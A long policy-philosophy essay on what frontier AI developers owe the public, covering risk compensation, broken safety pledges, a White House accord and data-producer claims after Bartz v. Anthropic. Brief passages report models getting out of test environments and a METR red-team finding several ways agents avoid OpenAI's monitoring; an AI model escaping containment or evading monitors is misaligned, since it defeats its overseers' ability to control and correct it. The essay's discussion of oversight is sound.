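If courts and legislatures let development continue, and some danger remains however careful the companies are, the farmer might say that anyone who puts her life at risk should at least pay her for it.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) defend a version of this demand. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If somebody builds a superintelligence, she bears a share of the risk like everyone else. They argue that fairness therefore requires that she also receive a "commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well".

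They generalize this into a Risk Compensation Principle, which covers any dangerous activity. Under this principle, policymakers should consider arranging payment to people for the risk that somebody else's activity imposes on them, whether or not the harm happens. The need is greatest where nobody could compensate the victims afterwards, because they would be dead or because whoever harmed them would have too little money or insurance.

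The principle is cautious, since policymakers need only "consider" such payments, and it does not specify which company owes the girl anything. Bostrom and his co-authors address readers who already give fairness some weight, and claim only that superintelligence should lead those readers to favour sharing the benefits with everyone.

### Who can claim, and when

The girl's claim rests only on her exposure to the risk. She has supplied no data and paid no taxes toward AI research, and she would have the same claim if her parents were billionaires. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want some share of the benefits to go to everyone who is alive at the transition to superintelligence or whom it could harm. The farmer's neighbour, who has contributed nothing, qualifies on the same terms.

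But the claim is only as large as the risk. If a company found a perfectly safe way to build superintelligence and became the richest in history by doing so, it would owe the girl nothing on this ground.

Courts usually award damages after an injury, which is too late here. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, suggested that if nothing can compensate a person for death, the next best thing might be to compensate everyone who runs the risk of it. He also described how people could benefit from damages that a court would award only after they died. While still alive, each person could sell the right to that payment to a company that bought many such rights. The price would be at most the payment multiplied by the chance of its falling due.

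That could work for plane crashes, but no company would pay for a right it could collect on only after the end of the world. The farmer therefore needs either money before anyone knows the outcome or a firm right, settled in advance, to a share of the benefits if things go well.

The wording of the Azerbaijan example suggests a share paid only if superintelligence succeeds. This is easier to finance, because a successful superintelligence would create the wealth to pay for it. But people who die of other causes before then would get nothing, and the share's value to the farmer depends on her power to enforce it. Once the danger has passed, a company that had only expressed good intentions would have little reason to pay her.

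### What the risk would cost

Regulators often price small risks of death by multiplying the probability by a sum of money per life. Suppose the sum is $1 million per person, rich or poor, that there are 8 billion people, and that AI will kill either all of them or none.

| Chance that everyone dies | Payment per person | Payment to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,700 | about $590 | $4.7 trillion |
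| 0.1% | $1,000 | $8 trillion |
| 1% | $10,000 | $80 trillion |
| 10% | $100,000 | $800 trillion |

Paying for even a 1-in-1,700 risk, the most that each of 35 releases could carry under a 2% total limit, would cost more than the combined value of two of the leading developers. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, November 19, 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By the start of December it was trading at about $1.4 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. OpenAI's figure is an asking price, and some analysts thought the company might have to lower it again, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts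 over valuation*.

The two companies are together worth $2.65 trillion. If their owners handed over every share, each person on Earth would get about $330, enough to pay for a risk of roughly one in 3,000. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, was worth another $3.44 trillion on November 20, according to figures in AktienCheck.de's *Alphabet-Aktie* (2026), and SpaceX, which has an AI division, about $1.95 trillion. The four are together worth about $8 trillion, enough to pay for a single 0.1% risk, although much of that value lies in search advertising and rockets. Paying for a 1% risk would cost ten times what the four are worth.

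Nozick proposed that society should permit an industry to pollute if the benefits exceed the costs, and that the most practical test is whether the people who benefit would pay enough to compensate the people harmed. A company's market value reflects only the profits its owners expect. A cure for heart disease might be worth far more to patients than they paid for it, so AI could still be worth its risks to the world as a whole. But the developers could not pay that compensation themselves, and their shares would be worth much less if investors thought they had to.

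### Where the pricing breaks down

These sums assume that the compensation people require rises in proportion to the risk. That is roughly true for small risks, and workers in dangerous jobs do accept extra pay for a slightly higher chance of dying. But it fails for large ones. A miner who accepts $1,000 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying will not accept $1 million for certain death, because he would have no use for the money.

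A little algebra shows where money runs out. Counting death as zero, let *u* be how good a person's life is now and *U* the best life that any amount of money could buy her. She gains from accepting a risk *p* only if

(1 − *p*) × *U* ≥ *u*,

so no payment is enough once *p* exceeds 1 − *u*/*U*. If unlimited wealth would make her life a quarter better, the limit is 20%. The table's method would price that risk at $200,000, and she should turn down any sum at all for anything larger.

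The limit is higher for the farmer than for a professor in Gothenburg, because money could improve her life more. Under a scheme that relied on people's own prices, endangering the poor would therefore cost the least. Her price also depends on whether she is asked what she would pay to avoid the risk or what she would accept to bear it. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, observe that what a man will pay his neighbour for silence depends on how rich he is, and that giving him a right to silence makes him richer. The farmer might be able to offer only $20 to be rid of a 0.1% risk and yet honestly demand $5,000 to accept it. Nobody can say which price is correct without first deciding whether she has a right to be free of the risk. The flat $1 million avoids valuing her life below a banker's, but it isn't her own price.

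Extinction would be harder to compensate than the table shows, because the table counts it as eight billion separate deaths. A mother who takes a dangerous job knows that her children will probably outlive her and can have the money. Extinction would kill them too, so she might refuse any payment for a risk that she would accept for herself alone. It is also impossible to pay people who would never be born.

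Payment also has a practical limit, because money is useful only if there are goods to buy with it. Bostrom and colleagues put world output in 2017 at $81 trillion. Handing out $80 trillion before AI had made the world richer would mostly push up prices.

### Charging for harm without crediting benefits

In a note to their principle, Bostrom and colleagues warn that it could discourage useful experiments and inventions. Making innovators pay for the dangers they create for others, without rewarding them for the benefits to others, might give them worse incentives than doing neither.

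Suppose a new model carries a 0.1% risk, priced at $8 trillion, and would bring the world $20 trillion in benefits. The developer can collect only $2 trillion of that from its customers. The world would gain $12 trillion on net, but a developer that had to pay the full $8 trillion would cancel the model.

This is a good objection to making the developer pay all the compensation, but a weaker objection to compensating the girl. Governments could fund part of her compensation by taxing those who gain most. A developer could also ask to pay less because of the good it does, but any reduction should depend on who benefits. Cheaper drugs in Boston do not help a village in Azerbaijan. Under Hansson's rule, each exposed person must gain from the arrangement as a whole, so the developer may subtract from the girl's payment only the benefits that reach her.

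### Whether payment buys permission

The developer owes the farmer compensation, but that doesn't tell us whether it was entitled to endanger her, because people can owe money whether or not they acted wrongly. A burglar owes his victim money, and leaving cash on the kitchen table doesn't excuse the burglary. A passer-by who smashes a pharmacy window to get insulin for a dying stranger should also pay for the glass, though she may have done nothing wrong.

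Calabresi and Melamed supply the usual terms for this problem. When a *property rule* protects something, anyone who wants to take it must buy it from the holder at a price she accepts, and she can refuse. A *liability rule* lets others take or destroy it if they pay an amount set by a court or another public body, even if she would have asked for more. If something is *inalienable*, the holder may not sell it. A property rule protecting the farmer's safety gives her the veto that would bring ordinary life to a halt. The Risk Compensation Principle, if it were the only rule, would work like a liability rule.

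The argument for liability rules is that vetoes can block bargains that would leave everyone better off. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, 1,000 people each own a plot of land that a neighbouring town wants for a park. Each plot is worth $8,000 to its owner, so the land should cost $8 million, and the 100,000 townspeople would together pay $10 million. If enough owners hold out for more than $10,000 in the hope of capturing the difference, the town never gets its park. A public body can solve this problem by setting the price and imposing it. *Optional Law in Property* describes a long dispute over whether property rules are more efficient when bargaining is easy, but a developer could not easily bargain with eight billion people.

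Calabresi and Melamed also describe cases where setting a price is pointless. If selling land to a polluter would injure so many neighbours that nobody would pay the resulting charge, forbidding the sale is more efficient than setting up a way to calculate the charge. And if no acceptably objective measure of the harm exists, the state must either ignore the harm or forbid the transaction. A substantial risk of extinction seems to meet both conditions, because the charge exceeds what the developers are worth and the figure of $1 million per life means little at that scale.

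Nozick asked why any act should be forbidden if its victim is fully compensated, meaning that she ends up no worse off than if the act had never happened. One of his answers is that people fear being harmed even when they know they will be compensated. If a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month and will give you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month afraid, even if you think $2,000 is a fair price for a broken arm. Someone who paid everybody he frightened might escape this objection, but Nozick thought that almost nobody could afford to. The objection is relevant to AI, as ABC News reports growing public unease about its risks.

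Nozick's other main answer is that there is no reason for one side to get all the gains from an agreement. Suppose a developer would pay the farmer up to $5,000 for her agreement, and she would accept as little as $1,000. A rule that lets the developer go ahead for $1,000 gives it the entire $4,000 surplus. The two would usually have negotiated a higher price, and the only reliable way to discover that price is to negotiate. So if AI makes its owners enormously rich, covering only the farmer's risk is a poor deal for her, and she has a reason to ask for part of the profit too.

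Nozick allowed that people may sometimes act first and pay later, when asking beforehand would be impossible or extremely expensive and the act causes no general fear. The obstacle had to be something other than the victim's refusal. He admitted that he had found no precise principle for these cases. Developers could say that asking eight billion people is expensive, but many of those people would refuse.

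For risky acts, he listed three options: forbid the act even with compensation, allow it if those actually harmed receive payment, or allow it if everyone exposed to the risk does. The Risk Compensation Principle resembles the third option, but it doesn't show that any particular AI model should be allowed. That depends on how large the danger is and whether there are safer ways to get the same benefits. A government could reasonably forbid a 10% risk while requiring payment for a 0.01% one.

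A company that had to stop could not claim its lost profits from the public. Nozick thought that some people restricted for safety deserve compensation, such as a person with epilepsy whom the law bars from driving. But he denied that you must compensate a man whom you stop from playing Russian roulette on you, or that a factory's neighbours must compensate it for giving up a very dangerous process.

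### Trading safety for money

Within limits, the two claims can be traded against each other. When a developer has taken every reasonable precaution and a small risk remains, a payment can help make it fair to expose the farmer to that risk. More safety also reduces the payment she can demand. At $1 million per life, halving a 0.1% risk reduces the total payment by $4 trillion, so a developer that had to pay would gladly spend $10 billion on the tests that achieved it. An equal dividend that didn't vary with the danger of the models would give the developer no such incentive, and might tempt it to buy public goodwill instead.

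Money is a much worse substitute for safety when the risk is large. Above a certain level of risk, no sum would leave the farmer better off, and developers would be unable to pay the required sum well before the risk reached that level. Even if she is poor enough to accept a cheque for a 10% risk, her consent is not enough. Her neighbours would face the same danger even if they had refused the same cheque, like the neighbours of the landowner who sells to a polluter.

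## What companies have promised the public

The farmer's claims so far depend on how dangerous AI is, and experts disagree widely about that. A claim based on a promise would not depend on the danger. If a company commits to stop building at a certain point and then carries on, the people it promised have a complaint even if the danger was slight and nothing went wrong. Developers have made many such commitments. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The farmer is part of humanity, but it is less clear that OpenAI has promised her anything.

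### What makes a promise binding

Like the contract over Hohfeld's salad, a promise creates a duty only to the people who received it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008). So a promise seems to need an addressee. The philosopher Stephen Darwall says the recipient must also accept it, because a promise is like a gift, which you can't give to somebody who turns it down. Judith Jarvis Thomson treats a promise as an invitation to rely on it, and on views like hers, breaking it wrongs the recipient only if the recipient loses something as a result.

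T. M. Scanlon, the contractualist from the section on risk, thinks that assurance is enough. In simplified form, his "Principle F" would apply to a company and a member of the public when:

1. the company voluntarily and intentionally leads her to expect that it will do something;
2. it knows that she wants to be assured of this;
3. it acts in order to assure her, and has good reason to believe that it has succeeded;
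4. she knows all this, and each side knows that the other understands.

The company must then do what it said, unless she releases it or it has a special justification.

In one of Scanlon's examples, a man asks you to promise not to repeat an embarrassing story about him, and you do. He would have done nothing differently if you had refused, so he hasn't relied on your promise, but you would still wrong him by telling the story. Pomona College's lecture notes *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) point out that the principle also requires you to do what you promised. If you have merely led somebody to expect something, Scanlon's other principles let you warn her that she is mistaken or compensate her for her losses instead. This difference matters a good deal when companies announce that they have changed their policies.

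The farmer has never read a developer's website and expects nothing from one, so she seems to fail Scanlon's test. Small children fail it too, yet most of us think promises to them count. A man who puts up a poster offering $100 for the return of his lost dog owes the money to whoever brings it back, even though he had nobody particular in mind. Hallie Liberto has argued that people can receive promises while absent, or before anybody has specified who they are, and that they can accept after the obligation has begun. A company the farmer has never heard of could therefore have made her a promise, if it committed itself to something definite and meant to reassure a group that includes her.

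Kyle Fruh thinks that oaths bind the people who swear them without being directed at anyone. If he is right and a pledge to humanity is an oath, then a company that breaks it acts wrongly but doesn't wrong the farmer, who again has no claim against it, as in Nowheresville.

### OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI's Charter includes both specific promises and oaths. The company promised to use any influence it gained over artificial general intelligence (AGI) "for the benefit of all". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise reads like an oath because a member of the public could not name an act that would keep or break it.

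In a more definite commitment, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI made the promise to calm outsiders' fear that companies would race and leave no time for precautions, and it comes close to meeting Scanlon's conditions. But OpenAI has not stopped competing with anyone, and outsiders cannot tell when the promise has fallen due, because OpenAI decides which rivals are safety-conscious enough to qualify and planned to work out the details case by case.

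"Fiduciary" is a legal term for someone who must manage things for another's benefit, as a trustee does. The word had some legal substance here because OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a charity. In a letter defending its plan to restructure, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the founders had believed a charity would be the most effective way to pursue the mission. Critics of an earlier plan argued in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that ending the charity's control would violate a "special fiduciary duty owed to the nonprofit's beneficiaries". The beneficiaries of such a broad charity usually cannot sue in American courts, however, and a state attorney general acts for them. If OpenAI owed the farmer anything as a charity, she would have to rely on officials she didn't elect to enforce it.

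OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, turning its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board and received about 26% of the shares, plus a right to more if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In its letter, OpenAI had presented the change as a way to give the charity more resources. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, the restructuring preserved the Charter, including the commitment to stop and assist, and some oversight by the attorneys general, but the charity lost its right to govern AGI once it exists.

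The foundation's percentage shrinks each time OpenAI sells new shares. Even if it stayed at 26%, the stake would be worth $325 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in late 2026, or about $40 for each person on Earth. The foundation may spend this on whichever good causes it likes.

The restructuring also drew attention to OpenAI's stated aim, which used to be AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Ebrahim, in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, noticed that the word "safely" was missing from a tax form released in November 2025. Gioino (2026) reported concerns that a company with profit-sharing investors on its board would give safety less weight.

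The removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement matters less than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's Charter had stated the mission without that word since 2018, although its next sentence promised an attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI". Willison, a programmer, extracted the mission statement from each tax filing from 2016 to 2024 and found a series of edits. Few people could have taken any one year's version as an assurance. A donor who gave money because OpenAI was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" has a much better complaint than the farmer.

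In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, Latsonas (2026) compares OpenAI to Ben, a vegan who lectures his friends for years about the harm meat does to humanity and then orders a steak. His friends may well think less of him, but he never promised them anything. Most mission statements, like Ben's lectures, don't make promises.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive replaced some of the old language with five principles, including "universal prosperity", and left out the commitment to stop and assist (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). He wrote that OpenAI might need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", which is vaguer and doesn't require OpenAI to give way to a rival. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* observed that under the fifth principle, adaptability, OpenAI reserves the right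 to change course. But Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, which is among the more definite commitments on the list and one that outsiders can check.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' money

Anthropic has relied more on its ownership structure. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, November 2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders' holding company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that control if the number of them in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

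This arrangement may make the directors more willing to give up profit for safety. It doesn't give the public a vote, and the farmer could not demand that the trustees replace a director. It is better evidence of good faith than a slogan because shareholders give something up for it, but it supports a promise only if Anthropic makes one.

The founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing their controlling vote. Because the pledge specifies a percentage and the donors are easy to identify, one could show that a founder had broken it. But the founders can choose the recipients, as with an imperfect duty, so the farmer could not complain if she received none of the money. The pledge also binds only the seven founders and does not cover the company's profits.

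### Promises to stop

Safety frameworks come closer to what the farmer needs. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

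At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a public pledge to governments called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so one that wants to continue developing or deploying a model can set them high.

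Elon Musk's xAI was among the signatories. It brought a draft to the Paris summit and promised to publish a revised version within three months, but missed that deadline in May 2025 without giving a public reason. It published a final version in August. The three-month delay may have harmed nobody, but on Scanlon's view that doesn't excuse it, and the company could easily have announced that it was running late.

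Anthropic's retreat was more serious. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. Anthropic (2026) said the new version kept what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

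The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance but argued that it had still broken promises that people had relied on. He also thought it had made future trust harder, between companies and with governments. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake.

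Anthropic can say that it never gave an unconditional assurance. It had always said it would update the policy, and in the October 2024 version it warned readers that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

Competition is still a poor reason for abandoning this promise. A promise to pause is needed only when a company has rivals or something to gain by continuing. The pressure that Anthropic cited in 2026 was foreseeable in 2023, and the pledge was worth having because it committed the company to pause despite that pressure.

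Anthropic would have a better defence if keeping the promise would harm the people it was meant to protect, say by letting a reckless rival take the lead. The farmer might then release Anthropic if it asked her. Since it can't ask everyone, a company in this position should at least give its reasons before it reaches the point where the promise applies, and let independent people test them. It should also keep any part of the promise that those reasons don't justify breaking. Unlike xAI, Anthropic gave notice. But notice is enough only if the company had merely raised expectations, and a pledge to pause under stated conditions looks much more like a promise. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which it could not release itself from by revising its own policy.

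Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on published risk reports, external review and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals. It also has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. One roadmap goal was to build an internal method of attacking the company's own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that would match or exceed the combined efforts of outsiders rewarded for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic had said only that it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. It met the goal in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), a few months after it had abandoned an earlier promise.

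On November 30, 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had nonetheless stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. The farmer is safer if Anthropic is willing. But without a promise or a law, it can resume releases when it likes, and she could not say that it owed her a longer wait.

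### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Each company promised to set up four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. The company would monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results.

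Of all these documents, the Accord best fits Scanlon's account, because its signatories set out to assure people. They wrote that they wanted a positive future "for the American people and the world", and that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology. They also said their companies were committed to the steps whether or not a law required them. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although it creates no new regulatory requirements. The public also had reason to want the assurance, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

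CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) report the deadlines that the White House announced on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same day.

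A company that has no auditor on New Year's Day will clearly have missed a commitment, but it is much less clear what the auditor must find. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. The auditor will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a developer could pass with weak controls that worked as designed. The companies promised to fix any problems that come up, but not to stop training while they do. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the Accord as a path to self-regulation but thought it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

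The public can at least read this document. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the administration had kept private an earlier voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish that framework. Companies may owe the government whatever they agreed to in private, but they can't have assured the public of terms it wasn't allowed to see.

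### Letting outsiders check

Promises about safety are unusually hard to check because the evidence is inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It likened them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) states that the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

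OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

This kind of access can expose a gap that the public would never have found. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR described how two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which models are trained by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

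Redactions are reasonable when a report would otherwise teach people how to get round a safeguard, but readers cannot tell whether a missing paragraph protected the public or the company. An assessor could reduce this problem by stating how much the company removed and whether the removals affect the conclusions. Assessors also get access through agreements with the companies they assess, and those agreements can leave out the most worrying system.

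Assessors could also help with a puzzle in Scanlon's theory. He discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. If promises bind because they give assurance, the pal seems to owe nothing. *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* (Encarnacion 2024) objects that Scanlon's approach wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises, and proposes a modified version. A developer shouldn't escape its obligations by becoming notorious for breaking them. An independent check gives people a reason to expect the company to keep its promises even when they no longer trust its word.

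### When a promise becomes a legal matter

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that voluntarily describes its safeguards can therefore face legal action if the description is false.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI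 safety probe*). Neither company has been found to have deceived anyone.

Even a successful case would be a poor fit for the farmer's complaint. The FTC protects consumers, and she has bought nothing. She also couldn't bring the case herself. The agency would ask whether a statement misled people, not whether the company must do what it said, so a developer could satisfy the FTC by replacing "we will pause" with "we may consider pausing".

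### Companies that promise nothing

The main weakness of basing the public's claims on promises is that a company can make no promises, or word them so carefully that they commit it to very little. If the public punishes only broken promises, lawyers will advise developers to stop making them. State laws that require safety frameworks limit this problem, but they leave much of the frameworks' content to the developer.

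Proposals to share AI wealth with the public do not by themselves commit a company to pay. The Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge to share extremely large profits, would bind only the companies that signed it. OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund was a policy recommendation to governments and didn't commit the company to pay for one.

The farmer can therefore hold xAI to the date it promised and the Accord's signatories to their promise of an auditor. She also has a fair complaint about Anthropic's old pledge to pause, if one accepts that a company can make promises to people who haven't heard of it. If a developer signs nothing and publishes only what the law requires, she needs some other ground for a claim against it, even if its models are the most dangerous.

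## Claims from having supplied data

Frontier AI developers train their models on other people's writing, pictures and code, even if they have promised the public nothing. Some of those people argue that they helped produce the models and should get a share of what the models earn. Their argument does not depend on AI being dangerous or on any developer breaking its word.

### A proposal from inside Anthropic

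In the summer of 2021, a few months after Anthropic was founded, its leaders circulated an internal memo called "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers", which became public as an exhibit in a copyright lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The fullest account of the memo is in *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay by RadicalxChange, a group that campaigns for new forms of ownership. The memo's author thought that large companies were training AI on the labour of a great many people, keeping the profits and, in the long run, making that labour obsolete. If nothing changed, the author expected that the companies would become less popular but keep taking the data, creators would restrict access to their work, and governments would eventually crack down on AI in general.

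As a remedy, the author proposed treating a trained model as a kind of corporation. People who supplied its data would hold equity in proportion to their contribution and receive a fraction of the profits. The memo describes this as "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age". Companies would grant the equity voluntarily at first, but over time the practice would become a norm and then a legal right.

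Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the margin that things might settle into such an arrangement anyway, "but not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony". He hoped to skip that stage by proposing the solution at the start. RadicalxChange credited the whole memo to Amodei in a newsletter, *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026), but wrote in the later essay that it did not know the author. The newsletter also describes how Andy Jones, an Anthropic researcher, drew a comparison with farming and forestry, where many small producers supply an essential input and market structures stop any single buyer from taking all the value.

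According to RadicalxChange, no AI company has built or publicly proposed such a scheme. The memo was private, so it cannot count as a promise. Amodei himself mentioned that "collective action problems" might prevent the arrangement. A company that paid for its data would have to compete with rivals that trained on the same material for free. That is a fair reason for a company not to pay alone, but it doesn't justify staying silent about a rule that would make every developer pay.

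The moral argument behind the memo is that a language model is a joint product, which would earn nothing if nobody had written the text it learned from. People who help make something valuable should share in what it earns, unless they have already been paid or have given up their share. Most writers, photographers and programmers have neither been paid nor given up their share, so developers owe them something.

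Most of the disagreement is over the middle principle. A chemistry teacher has no claim to a share of a former pupil's drug company, although the company might not exist without her. Defenders of data claims therefore need to explain why a person whose novel trained a model is more like a co-author than like the teacher. They can point out, first, that the teacher was paid and, second, that the developer copied the novel word for word and now sells a service that can write competing ones. These are real differences, but the first disappears if the developer has bought a licence, and the second is weak for someone who contributed a restaurant review.

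### Who gets money from *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The lawsuit that revealed the memo led to the largest copyright settlement in American history, but the payments have little to do with the memo's proposal. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training the company's model, Claude, on books was fair use, which copyright law allows without the owner's permission. But he found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books to a "central library", according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion rather than go to trial over the piracy.

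Another judge approved the deal on July 20, 2026. By then, authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Each work brings about $3,000, four times the usual statutory minimum. The default for most books is an even split between author and publisher, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ*. The lawyers received about $101.5 million. Owners of 1,802 works opted out, and some are suing separately.

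In November 2026 the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website told claimants to expect first payments of about 70% of each award in the week of November 23. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported that several people had appealed against the settlement.

To qualify, a book needed a standard identifying number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ* explains that these requirements excluded many books in the pirated collections, including foreign editions and unregistered books. Many of the 7 million files were also duplicates, so the gap between that figure and the number of eligible works overstates how many authors missed out. The court overruled objections from unregistered authors and from federal employees, whom the class definition excluded, because the settlement left them free to sue. Authors Alliance's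 *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) suggests that some of them may now do so. The case never included people whose blog posts, photographs or code trained Claude.

The settlement compensated even the winners only for piracy. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them for training, and Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026) reports that Alsup found this lawful. Under his ruling, Anthropic would have owed the authors nothing if it had bought all its books, even if their writing had improved Claude just as much. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) also divides the fund equally per work, regardless of how much each one improved Claude. It settles past claims and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

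Anthropic is worth about $1.4 trillion, so a 1% equity stake would be worth $14 billion, more than nine times the settlement. Whether data producers deserve 1%, 30% or nothing depends on how one measures their contribution.

### What one dataset adds

Suppose a developer can train an image model on either or both of two similar collections of photographs, A and B. The model earns 90 with one collection and 100 with both, because the second collection contains little that is new. Without the developer, or without any photographs, nobody earns anything.

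The obvious measure of a collection's contribution, how much the model's earnings would fall without it, makes the photographs seem nearly worthless even though the model could not exist without them. Removing either A or B alone lowers earnings by 10, but removing both lowers them by 100. The measure also can't be used to divide the money, because removing the developer lowers earnings by 100 too. Paying the developer and the suppliers of A and B on this basis would require 120 when the model earns only 100.

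Still, each photographer could get at most about 10 by bargaining alone. If A's owner asked for more, the developer could drop A and use B.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, corrects for this. It assumes that the parties join one at a time, credits each with the increase in earnings when it joins, and averages the results over every possible order:

| Order of joining | Developer adds | A adds | B adds |
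|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, A, B | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Developer, B, A | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| A, developer, B | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| B, developer, A | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| A, B, developer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, developer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 63.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

Each collection gets 18.3 instead of 10, because in some orders it arrives when the developer has no other photographs. The three shares add up to 100.

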